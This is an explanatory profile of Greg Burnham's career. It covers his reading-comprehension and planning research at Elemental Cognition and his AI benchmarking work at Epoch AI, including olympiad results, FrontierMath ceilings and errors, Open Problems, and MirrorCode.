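# Greg Burnham: from machine reasoning research to AI benchmarking at Epoch AI

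## Background and research at Elemental Cognition, to 2024

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in artificial intelligence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare what AI systems can do. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and outsiders rely on them to judge how fast AI is improving. Burnham's team builds some of these benchmarks, so its decisions about what to include affect what the public can learn about new models.

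A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems all score near the top and it no longer distinguishes between them. This usually happens somewhat short of 100%, because most tests contain a few questions with wrong or disputed answers. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a 2026 Epoch AI podcast episode, the host said most benchmarks last a matter of months. Burnham's counterexample was GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions from late 2023, which he thought had lasted about two years. A benchmark can also be poor from the start if it measures something nobody needed to know, a fault Burnham was writing about several years before he joined Epoch.

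### Ferrucci's company

He was then at Elemental Cognition, which David Ferrucci founded in 2015 to build systems that understand language and reason about what they read. Ferrucci had led IBM's development of Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The company's undated leadership page lists Burnham among the technical leaders as "Manager, Knowledge Capture & Application Frameworks" but gives no details of his education. The company used "knowledge capture" to mean turning a customer's business rules into a form that a program can reason with.

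His name appears on much earlier inventions by the group. *Architecture and processes for computer learning and understanding* (Ferrucci, Barborak and colleagues, 2020), a patent with Burnham among its nine inventors, describes a program that reads a story, builds a provisional model of what happens in it, and then questions people to find errors in the model. The program uses their answers to correct both that model and its general picture of the world, then moves on to progressively harder stories. The first application in this family of patents dates from 24 June 2016, according to the European Patent Office's record of the same title (2020). Trea's *Greg Burnham*, a listing of patents by inventor, shows nine US patents from the family under his name, issued between December 2019 and May 2020.

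Anyone building such a program needs to know which facts a model of a story must contain to count as an understanding of it. In 2020 Burnham and five colleagues proposed an answer and used it to criticise the tests other researchers relied on.

### Defining comprehension before testing it

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, took aim at the field of machine reading comprehension, in which a system reads a passage and answers questions about it. Jesse Dunietz was the first author and Burnham the second; the others were Akash Bharadwaj, Owen Rambow, Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Ferrucci. (Burnham, on the Epoch AI podcast, recalled a critique of benchmarks from around 2019 as the one AI paper he wrote, though he is also an author of a 2024 paper from the company.)

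By then, neural networks had matched or beaten people on several reading benchmarks, but they still made basic mistakes and did badly on new data. Most researchers responded by writing harder questions, such as ones that needed common sense or linked facts from several sentences. Dunietz and colleagues accepted the question-and-answer format but objected to using difficulty to decide what the questions should be about. They compared this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises in the gym look hard.

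They argue that reading tests should serve the tools people eventually want, such as one that judges whether a client's story supports a lawsuit or one that searches patients' histories for candidates for a medical trial. Such a tool has to get particular facts out of the text, and it makes no difference to the lawyer whether a fact takes seven steps of inference or none. A test designed to be difficult may happen to cover the facts that matter, but a high score gives little assurance that a system can extract them.

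The paper finds this problem in the usual ways of collecting questions. Without guidance, crowd workers tend to write simple questions that a system can answer by matching words, and when told to be trickier, they still ask about whatever interests them. Search-engine queries reflect real needs, but designers find a document for each query afterwards, so the question covers only a small part of the text. School exams leave out what any pupil would find obvious. Programs that generate questions could in principle cover a chosen body of content, but most of those in use aimed at a style of reasoning instead. bAbI, a set of tasks about characters moving around a simple simulated world, came closest to what the paper sought, but the paper describes its texts as unrealistically simple.

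Most of these methods miss obvious facts. Nobody thinks to ask whether a dog is still in the yard after it has run indoors, but a machine may get that wrong.

The authors therefore argued that a test designer should first pick a class of texts, then write down the minimum a system must grasp from any one of them, and only then write questions. They called this minimum a Template of Understanding, a list of question types that the designer can fill in with the people and events of a particular text. They made one for short stories, because customer complaints, medical histories and intelligence dispatches are all stories of a kind, and psychologists had already studied what people keep track of when they read a story. They preferred fiction for the tests because a system cannot find the facts of an invented story anywhere else.

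The template's four parts follow a 1995 study of human readers by Zwaan and colleagues. In the short story the paper uses as its running example, it is raining when Allie arrives. A dog named Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain, and runs back in.

- Spatial questions concern where people, things and events are, and how this changes. Rover is in the yard from the time he runs out until he runs back, and in the house from then on.
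- Temporal questions concern what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts. Allie arrives just before Rover goes out, and it is still raining when the story ends.
- Causal questions concern how one event or state mechanically brings about another. Rover feels the rain because he has gone outside, and things that are outside in the rain tend to get rained on.
- Motivational questions concern how beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions. Rover runs inside because he would rather not get rained on.

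That last answer is too short by the paper's standard. People accept many kinds of answer to a "why" question, so the paper sets a form for them, drawing on philosophical work about causation. It treats every such question as containing an implicit contrast: why did Rover go in *rather than stay where he was*? A full answer then compares the two outcomes step by step. If Rover runs in, he will be inside, because running to a place results in being there, and he will keep dry. If he stays put, he will be outside and get wet. He prefers the first outcome because most dogs do. Each link needs support, either from the story (it is raining, Rover is outside) or from general knowledge, and the explanation stops when it reaches general knowledge. The paper's example of a purely mechanical case is a houseplant that looks brown rather than green because it is unhealthy, and is unhealthy because it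 gets too little light.

The authors tried the template with five annotators and twelve stories to see whether different people would get the same result. The annotators mostly agreed on what happened and in what order. They also gave similar causes and motives, which pleasantly surprised the authors, although the annotators divided their explanations into steps differently and sometimes left out facts that seemed self-evident. Sketching each scene first helped with the spatial questions. These were early impressions, and the paper gives no figures for agreement. To merge several people's answers into one marking scheme, the authors proposed a method from research on summaries that weights each fact by how many annotators included it.

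The template is a minimum standard. It leaves out a story's message, its likeness to other stories and most questions about counting, so a system could meet it and still be a poor reader. The argument's link to applications has the least evidence behind it. The authors used imagined examples and research on human readers to infer what a legal or medical tool would need, but did not check whether systems that do well on the template make better tools.

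### Two stories and one model

The authors tested whether the systems of the day already met this standard, since the argument would have had little practical point if they did. They took two stories from RACE, a benchmark of English exam questions for Chinese school students. One annotator wrote out the full set of template answers for each story and turned every statement into a multiple-choice question. The annotator and several others then wrote wrong answers meant to tempt a system that merely matches words. Some of these answers slightly changed the correct one, and others borrowed phrases from the relevant part of the passage.

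They also wrote at least one reworded variant of each question. In one story, a man gets a ride home by pretending to guide the driver, Mr. Green, to a hotel. One question is about what really happened on the drive, and its variant is about how the man's directions turned out. This gave 201 questions in 98 groups, of which 71% concerned causes or motives. They scored each question separately. To test whether right answers held up when a question was reworded, they also scored each group, giving credit only if every variant was answered correctly.

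The model was XLNet, a large language model from 2019. After extra training on RACE, it scored 81.75% on the ordinary RACE test, within five points of the best single model of the time. On the new questions it scored 37%, compared with 96% for people and 15% for guessing. Scored by groups, it got 20%, compared with 93% for people and 4% for guessing. Rewording lowered people's score by 3 points and XLNet's by 17, so many of XLNet's correct answers did not reflect a stable grasp of the fact. On questions about space and time it scored only 33%, compared with 20% for guessing.

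This small pilot used one model, two stories and two human testers, both colleagues of the authors. The authors argued that the result would hold for other leading models because all were of the same general type. This was a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

Differences in question format also weaken the comparison with the 81.75%. RACE questions have four options, while the new ones averaged 5.1, with wrong answers that the writers had designed as traps. When a question had more than four options, the authors split it into smaller questions and gave credit only if XLNet answered all of them correctly. These features would lower a score whatever the questions were about. The authors adjusted the chance figure for the splitting, but they had no control set of ordinary exam questions with equally tempting wrong answers. The test therefore shows convincingly that XLNet's RACE score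 overstated its understanding of these two stories, but it is weaker evidence that the *content* of ordinary RACE questions was to blame.

XLNet's score is now outdated. Burnham said on the Epoch AI podcast that models could do the easier question-answering tasks starting roughly with GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The argument about how to choose questions does not depend on any particular model's performance.

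### From stories to rulebooks

By the time of GPT-4, the company was selling systems that help people plan and do research. Patent Leaderboard's *Gregory H. Burnham* lists him as a co-inventor on two patents from 2024. The first, "Interactive research assistant—multilink", dates from 12 March and also names Ferrucci, Aditya Kalyanpur, Shirin Saleem, Jose Barrera and Kailash Karthik Saravanakumar. *Interactive research assistant* (Ferrucci, Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that searches a body of text, joins its findings into chains of evidence and shows the user the supporting passages. The second patent, "Information and dialog models for education", dates from 3 September and also names Ferrucci and David Melville.

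Elemental Cognition made a larger claim for its approach in the paper *Beyond LLMs* (2024), which compared GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with planning systems the company had built. Burnham was the third of seven authors, all from the company. The others were Jennifer Chu-Carroll, Andrew Beck, David Melville, David Nachman, Erdem Özcan and Ferrucci.

The paper is about constraint satisfaction, or finding an arrangement that follows every rule in a set, and optimisation, or finding the best such arrangement. Scheduling a hospital's nurses is a typical case. GPT-4 did badly even on puzzles of this kind. When asked for a 16-by-16 Sudoku grid, it explained the rules correctly but produced a grid that broke them. Its explanation described the first column as containing every symbol once, but the column consisted of four symbols repeated.

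The company's platform was a neuro-symbolic system that combined a language model with a program that reasoned by explicit logical rules. It was nicknamed the "LLM Sandwich" because language models handled the conversation at both ends and the logic program did the reasoning in the middle. A developer described the rules of a business in ordinary English, and a language model helped rewrite them in Cogent, a restricted form of English in which every sentence had one exact meaning. A compiler checked the Cogent text for errors and converted it into logic. When a customer made a request, a language model translated it into commands for the reasoning engine, which either found the best plan that satisfied all the rules or identified the rule that prevented one.

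Translating rules into Cogent is knowledge capture, the area named in Burnham's job title. He is also a co-inventor, with Ferrucci, Beck and others, of a "machine-learning assisted natural language programming system". Patent Leaderboard lists the patent's issue date as September 2025.

Chu-Carroll and colleagues tested three applications. Projecto, a prototype, assigned employees to projects. A system already in use on the website of the airline alliance Oneworld planned round-the-world trips, which must obey a long list of fare rules; the test covered only the order of the cities. Classpath planned the remaining semesters of a student's degree at a university that the company could not name under its contract. In each test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the same business rules in its instructions and asked it to produce the best plan it could. They then gave it back its invalid plans to see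 whether it would recognise the plans as invalid and could repair them with small changes.

The company's systems scored 100% on every measure. GPT-4's results were these:

| | Workforce planning | Travel planning | Degree planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of planning problems | 87 | 137 | 40 |
| Plans that obeyed all the rules | 46% | 77% | 10% |
| Plans that were also the best possible | 0% | 51% | 10% |
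| Plans that obeyed the rules, hardest fifth of problems | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Invalid plans that GPT-4 recognised | 2% | 75% | 42% |
| Recognised plans that it then repaired | 0% | 47% | 7% |

Travel looks like an exception, which the authors explained by noting that most round-the-world itineraries are valid if the traveller simply finishes one continent before going on to the next. When they replaced the fare rules GPT-4 was supposed to reason from with that single instruction, its share of valid plans rose from 77% to 84%. Even when GPT-4 correctly labelled an itinerary invalid, it mostly gave the wrong reason.

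Elemental Cognition was testing its own product on the kind of problem it was built to solve. The authors acknowledged that GPT-4 was a general-purpose model and that their own systems cost more to develop, and said they had expected to win. A perfect score is also less impressive for a logic engine than for a language model, because a complete search will find the best plan if the developers have stated the rules correctly and the system has understood the request. The comparison would have been more informative if GPT-4 had been combined with a standard solver, or at least allowed to write and run code.

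The repair test was harder on GPT-4 than it may appear, since it consisted entirely of problems that GPT-4 had already got wrong. Every plan in the test was invalid, so it could not measure how often GPT-4 would have rejected a valid one. A 77% success rate on 137 itineraries also leaves about 31 failures, but the repair test used 20, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Even so, GPT-4 did badly at degree planning, where nine in ten of its plans broke the university's rules. That finding is a believable account of what the model could do when it simply wrote out an answer, but it is out of date. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, and current models can write and run programs. A current model can put the rules into a form that a solver accepts, run the solver and check the plan, which makes problems of the size in this paper routine. A rulebook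 for ten employees and twenty projects is a much smaller job than one that Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski described on the Epoch AI podcast, in which AI systems recreated a program of about 16,000 lines without seeing the original code.

The authors had predicted that language models trained end to end would keep running into "fundamental limitations", and that new architectures like their own would be needed to overcome them. They were right that exact reasoning is best left to an exact tool, but they did not foresee how well a general-purpose model would learn to operate the tool by itself.

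## Joining Epoch AI and writing for Gradient Updates, 2025 to 2026

Epoch AI introduced itself in its launch notice, *Announcing Epoch*, as a group that would study and forecast trends in machine learning. Much of its work is still measurement. *Our latest work* includes an estimate that the AI developer Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. *AI in math*, which gathers Epoch's work on mathematics, reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Epoch also combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index.

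Burnham joined Epoch AI in May 2025. Before that he wrote Lemmata, a personal newsletter about AI and mathematics. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter quotes him on "starting as a researcher at Epoch AI in May". The entry omits the year, but Lemmata covered a contest held in early 2025, and he was writing for Epoch by that July.

That contest was the AIME, an American school competition whose questions have whole-number answers. In *AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), Burnham went through the models' solutions problem by problem and noticed that they tended to calculate where a good student would look for a shortcut. One problem asked for the area of a seven-sided figure. A person can see that its pieces match the pieces of a triangle in area, but the models set up coordinates and worked through the algebra. A reader who had written physics questions for another benchmark replied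 that he had seen the same preference for calculation over visualisation. The models also made careless slips. An OpenAI model, asked in effect for sets of four digits that add up to 18, included 1, 3, 5 and 8, which add up to 17. On another problem, a model once gave the right answer after completely wrong reasoning, which a test that marks only answers cannot detect.

In Epoch AI's January 2026 podcast episode *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Burnham still introduced himself as a researcher. The undated team list in Epoch AI's *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* gives his title as senior researcher. By 1 May, Epoch AI was describing him as the leader of its benchmarking team.

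### The newsletter

Gradient Updates was about five months old when he arrived. Erdil (2024), in *Announcing Gradient Updates*, introduced it as a weekly newsletter that would address one question per issue, less formally than a research paper. Ege Erdil, then a senior researcher at Epoch, led it and wrote most of it. The first issue examined what American export controls had meant for Chinese AI, and the second examined why leading language models had become smaller. Erdil later left to launch a company, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu, as the two discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Other Epoch staff now write the issues under their own names. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* states that the posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

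Burnham wrote for Gradient Updates most often in the second half of 2025, when he published at least four essays: two on a mathematics olympiad, one on FrontierMath and one on OpenAI's revenue. He contributed less often in 2026, with an essay in May on what should replace the older reasoning benchmarks and another in August on what benchmarks are for. The August essay was his only one in the ten issues from 25 May to 27 August. Epoch AI's Substack archive shows no further essays by him up to 9 October.

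### What a gold medal would mean

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students attempt six problems over two days, and experts grade their written proofs. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), published by Epoch AI shortly before the July contest, Burnham tried to distinguish AI results that would show a new ability from those that would only attract press coverage.

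He started from the 2024 results, when AlphaProof, a specialised Google system that writes proofs in a formal language, solved four of the six problems with the help of a separate geometry program. One was Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. AlphaProof solved it by applying the given property repeatedly in a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. It failed on two combinatorics problems that seemed to need an idea and could not be solved by lengthy routine work. General-purpose language models were further behind, solving two of six problems on the comparable American olympiad.

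Burnham therefore thought a medal would be a poor signal. The threshold for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, so a machine could win gold simply by working through problems that people find tedious. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, nearly all of it from this scenario. He gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would find a creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, usually the hardest of each day.

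Google and OpenAI then announced experimental language models that had each solved five problems, just enough for gold. Problem 3 was among them.

In Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, published on 7 August 2025, Burnham argued that people learned little about new capabilities from the medals. He relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five solved problems were all rated 25 or lower, and the unsolved one was rated 50, a level Chen calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved a Problem 6 rated 40. The contest had no problems in the range where a model could have shown something new. Problem 3, about a function on whole numbers, becomes manageable once the solver tries prime numbers, an obvious step.

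Problem 1 interested him more, though it was the easiest for people. It asks about lines covering a triangle of points. A person sees that one line must run along a side, and that removing that line and the points on it leaves the same problem on a smaller triangle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra for that step, much as they had on the AIME. Burnham credited them with reliability, since they had one submission each and left no logical gaps in the five proofs.

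The ratings support his case that the problems were uninformative, but they do not justify his forecast, and he did not return to it in the August essay. He had given only a 5% chance to an event that occurred, because he had judged a problem's difficulty by its place on the paper, and this Problem 3 was unusually easy for its place. He had also expected the models to solve about three problems, and they solved five. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the first essay's arguments "so prescient", which fits his reasoning better than his probabilities. The reader quoted the essay's warning about a contest with few hard combinatorics problems, which concerned AlphaProof but also applied to the language models.

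### How much of FrontierMath was within reach?

An olympiad has six problems a year, so one odd problem can distort the result. FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of hard, unpublished mathematics problems, is much larger. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) lists 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days, and a model gets no partial credit.

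In October 2025, the best score on a single run through Tiers 1 to 3 was 29%. Burnham wanted to know how many of the problems at least one model had solved at least once. He reasoned that if a model can sometimes find the right idea, a later model will probably find it reliably. Lucky guesses hardly affect this count because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

Other benchmarks had provided some evidence that the share of problems solved at least once grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If so, each doubling of attempts adds the same amount to that share, and enough attempts would solve every problem. FrontierMath might then already have been close to saturation. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Burnham ran GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, 32 times on the 290 problems in these tiers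 that Epoch keeps private. He also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

| Number of runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | no data |

GPT-5's first doubling added 5.4 percentage points and its last added only 1.5, with each gain about a point smaller than the one before. Burnham extended that pattern and guessed that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, however often he ran it.

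He then pooled all 127 of Epoch's runs of various models and called the result "pass@the-kitchen-sink". Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models had solved many of the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added just one that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, which Burnham attributed to its web search, since some problems depend on adapting obscure results.

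He reached 70% by adding an estimate of what further runs might yield. He extended the curves for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which gave 7 points together, assuming no overlap in the new problems they solved. He had no good curve for the other models, so he gave them another 6 points in total, the same as ChatGPT Agent, for a sum of 57 + 7 + 6 = 70. He allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems, which left about 20% that were sound but probably too hard for the models of the time.

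Most of these choices push the ceiling up, which is the right direction for a claim of "less than 70%". The weak point is the flattening curve. Burnham acknowledged that it might still be rising very slowly without limit, and he tried to check by giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems. It solved none. But he also described a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it about once in 1,024 attempts, and Burnham said he would still count it as within reach. Even if all ten problems had been of that kind, the check would have found no solutions about 38% of the time. It rules out a large stock of problems that GPT-5 solves once in a hundred tries, and says much less about the rarer successes that his own definition includes. (A software bug had also made him run GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting when he meant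 to use the high one. He thought this might move its ceiling by a few points.)

Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in September 2026 in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model also solved the only remaining problem in the tier that no AI had solved before. This does not refute the 70% estimate, which concerned 2025 models on Tiers 1 to 3. The new score came from a newer model on a different set of problems, which Epoch had revised in the meantime. Testing the estimate properly would require running the 2025 models thousands more times on the original problems, and few people now have a reason to pay for that.

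The later score is more relevant to a question Burnham had raised at the end of the essay. He wrote that future gains would show better reliability if they came from problems some model had already solved once, and a real advance in capability if they came from problems no model had solved. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when Epoch launched it in July 2025. Even allowing for the revision, better reliability alone is very unlikely to explain a rise from there to 97.6%. His ceiling may well have been right for the models he studied, but it was little help in predicting how soon new ones would pass it.

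### OpenAI's revenue

In one of his 2025 essays, Burnham used data from company accounts to examine whether any company had grown as fast as OpenAI was reportedly forecasting for itself, from $13 billion in revenue in 2025 to $100 billion by 2028 or 2029. The technology news site The Decoder reported that Epoch could find only seven American companies in the past fifty years whose revenue had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in ten years or less. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten, compared with about three years in OpenAI's forecast.

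A company that grows tenfold in seven years grows about 39% a year. To get from $13 billion to $100 billion by 2028, OpenAI would have to nearly double its revenue every year, and reaching $100 billion by 2029 would still require growth of about 67% a year. The comparison shows convincingly that the plan had no precedent. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would succeed, because seven companies are a small sample and none of them sold a product much like OpenAI's.

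Revenue then grew even faster. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic had nearly caught up with OpenAI, so OpenAI alone was still far short of $100 billion, and an annualised figure projects current sales over a full year. But the combined figure had grown 3.5-fold in about eight months, which makes the seven precedents look like a poor basis for doubting the projection.

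### Choosing what to ask

By 2026 Burnham's focus had shifted from interpreting benchmark scores to judging which benchmarks were worth having. In *RIP classic benchmarks*, published by Epoch AI on 5 May, he declared the standard design for reasoning tests obsolete. That design uses short, text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts answer better than machines. He proposed giving up at least one of those features, for example by adding images or setting much longer tasks, and accepted that such tests would cost more to make.

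In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (14 August 2026), Burnham first asks what people need to find out, as he did in his 2020 paper on reading tests. His nine questions cover economics and the causes of AI progress, and he matches them to benchmarks where he can.

The first is whether AI can do a whole job. Epoch's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task, and most benchmarks also test small, well-defined pieces of work. Burnham points to the Remote Labor Index, in which people compare AI work on real freelance projects with what a human delivered. His favourite is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. He expects more tests like these, perhaps as repeated case studies, which would be harder to compare than scores.

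He also asks which capability will next have a large economic effect, and suggests cybersecurity, computer use and help with factory repairs as candidates. Another of his questions is whether the gap between leading and trailing developers is the same in every field. A trailing developer might look closer to the front than it is by concentrating on a few prominent areas, such as coding, or by tuning its models to do well on benchmarks.

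Epoch's own index can summarise many benchmarks in a single number only because their scores rise and fall together, and Burnham admits that nobody is sure why. Developers may buy training data for every field at once, or a general ability, something like IQ in people, may affect all the scores. The correlation has limits. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores overall and in mathematics, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

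Four of the questions are about how AI systems improve: whether they can do AI research themselves, whether they learn from repeated attempts, how much longer thinking helps, and how far training in one field carries over to others. Epoch's benchmark EBR-bench tests learning from repeated attempts by having a model play a long strategy board game many times. Models played tolerably from the start but had shown little or no improvement with practice. Such learning matters for safety testing because a developer's tests before release cannot establish an upper limit on the abilities of a system that improves in use. Burnham also reports some evidence that training carries over between fields, as models did nearly as well at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones.

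Burnham's ninth question is whether AI can have new ideas. His informal impression in August was that mathematicians saw AI's insights so far as the kind that people regularly have. But practice was changing fast, and by Epoch's count, 6% of new mathematics preprints that month credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. He hoped that FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's collection of unsolved research problems, would make a surprising idea easier to spot, since its designers choose problems that have a reasonable chance of needing one.

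## Leading Epoch AI's benchmarking team, 2026

Burnham discussed his work with his colleagues Tom Adamczewski and Anson Ho on the Epoch AI podcast of 1 May 2026. Besides running the team, he reviews every problem that mathematicians submit to FrontierMath: Open Problems, and he admitted that this limits how fast the collection can grow. He had also directed a benchmark of chess puzzles, for which Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code. He looked at the puzzles, told the model what they lacked, and asked it for suggestions when its search found too few of the right kind.

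Chess interested Burnham because AI developers presumably put little effort into training models for it. A model that reasons well in general should be able to apply its mathematical skill to chess puzzles, but progress had been halting. Such a test is useful only while it stays fairly obscure, and Burnham thought developers had already tuned their models somewhat to ARC-AGI, a well-known set of reasoning puzzles.

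### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

In the original FrontierMath, each problem's writer already knows the answer. Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, recalls that thirty mathematicians, himself included, met in Berkeley in May 2025 to write Tier 4. Each answer had to be one exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the question, so that nobody would have to check a proof.

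An unsolved problem has no known answer to compare with, so Open Problems uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to test. *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's January 2026 notice launching a pilot of 14 problems, includes an example from number theory. The solver must find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, called the Mathieu group M23. A program can quickly check any proposed polynomial, but nobody knew how to find one, and even a very large computer search had no real prospect of success. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, so the solver submits an algorithm, and the program runs it on large numbers for which mathematicians have no construction. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm is right.

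Working mathematicians propose the problems. Three of them, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, form an editorial board that judges significance on four levels, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. A "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "breakthrough" is a result that the typical mathematician would want to know about, even if they work in another field. A program must be able to check the answers, which excludes much of mathematics and favours combinatorics and number theory. Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could confirm, so an AI system's failure on any one problem means little.

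Epoch wanted a fixed list because the famous AI results prove only that AI can sometimes solve important problems. A list chosen in advance also shows how many problems AI has not solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls this number the "denominator". The list doesn't show how many attempts a success took. Epoch runs leading models four times on each problem, but in June 2026 it stopped displaying their failed attempts on its website. It also sells access to the checking programs. Buyers must report any success, and as of September OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI had also paid for the original FrontierMath, but Epoch alone owns Open Problems.

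### How many has AI solved?

In his count for autumn 2026, Yang-Hui He lists ten of the 49 problems as solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The ten are six of the 22 moderately interesting problems, two of the 18 "solid results", one of the six "major advances" and one of the three breakthroughs. The success rate does not fall steadily as significance rises, though the top two levels have too few problems to establish a pattern.

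The share of solutions credited to AI depends on Epoch's rules for assigning credit. According to the list of changes on the benchmark's main page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch credited the M23 solution to humans on 11 August. It did so because one of the solution's authors, who had worked with AI, said it was practically impossible to separate the AI's reasoning from their own. After more cases like this, Epoch introduced a "human + AI" label on 16 September for solutions in which AI was instrumental but did not work alone. Under the old rule, half of the ten solutions would have counted as human.

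Epoch has also removed problems that AI had solved. The first AI solution settled a conjecture that Will Brian had published with Paul Larson in 2019 and had failed several times to prove, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Brian had rated the problem moderately interesting and planned to write up the solution for publication. On 31 July, Epoch dropped it, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. In March, Epoch had dropped another problem for which there was an AI-generated solution, on the ground that no solution would be publishable in its own right. Each decision may have been correct, but a problem tends to look less impressive once someone has solved it. Epoch had recorded the ratings in advance to guard against this kind of second thought, and both removals lowered AI's total. (Other removals had a different cause. Epoch dropped two problems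 in July, including one about knots that it had listed as a breakthrough, because its programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.)

The count of ten is probably already too low. One problem on the list amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any four-dimensional space that matches the sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers released on 4 December 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026).

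Adamczewski and Burnham addressed the missing record of attempts with a second benchmark, introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom selected as both significant and difficult. A model can spend $300 on each problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra repeated attempts and larger budgets, at a cost of over $220,000, and its total rose to five. These results probably understate its ability to find proofs, because translating a proof into Lean can itself take a huge amount of work. One earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

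### Errors in the original set

On 11 May 2026, ten days after the podcast, Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath's four tiers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epoch published a corrected set a month later, having revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all. The paper attributes the review to Epoch as an organisation and does not mention Burnham.

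Such errors are easy to miss when the answer is a single number, because a computer counts any difference from the author's number as the model's mistake and nobody reads the working. Stump and 48 other mathematicians found similar errors in a benchmark of 100 questions that they wrote in spring 2026. An AI review flagged 16 possible errors, and the group removed three questions. They later corrected the answers to four more questions, changing three of them to the answers an OpenAI model had given.

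The errors also affect Burnham's 70% estimate for Tiers 1 to 3, which allowed for errors in at most 10% of the problems. If fatal errors were equally common in every tier, about 97 of the 290 problems he studied had one, so faulty problems could account for most of the 125 that no model had solved. The 70% ceiling may have been right as a limit on scores, but it probably had less to do with difficulty than he thought. The calculation is rough, because Tier 4 may have had more errors than the other tiers, and a model can sometimes match the expected answer to a faulty question.

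### MirrorCode and early saturation

Adamczewski was the main engineer of MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch developed with METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In MirrorCode, an AI must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Programs range from about ten lines to tens of millions, so Adamczewski hoped he could always find a harder one.

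By May, AI systems could rebuild the 16,000-line program he had described, a job he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They had not finished the hardest tasks, such as rebuilding Apple's programming language Pkl, which has roughly 100,000 lines of code. Those attempts used up to about a billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and his best guess was that the systems would succeed if they could use more tokens.

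Models had therefore saturated many of the early tasks before he released the benchmark. Ho suggested that pessimists would take this as evidence of how hard it had become to make new tests, but Burnham called it a win. He argued that even a benchmark on which models score 100% at release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite result. He recommended building small benchmarks quickly. He said a team should first try a sample task by hand on a current model, then publish a few problems from the hard end of the intended range, and move on if models solve them.

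However, testing questions on current models does not make a benchmark last long. The Leipzig group accepted a question only if at least two of five leading models failed it. The best model solved 44 of the 100 questions in a single run in May and 91 in September, when models could also search the web and run code. This supports Burnham's advice to keep benchmarks small, since a team that had spent a year on those questions would have had little time to use them.

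### What a score can support

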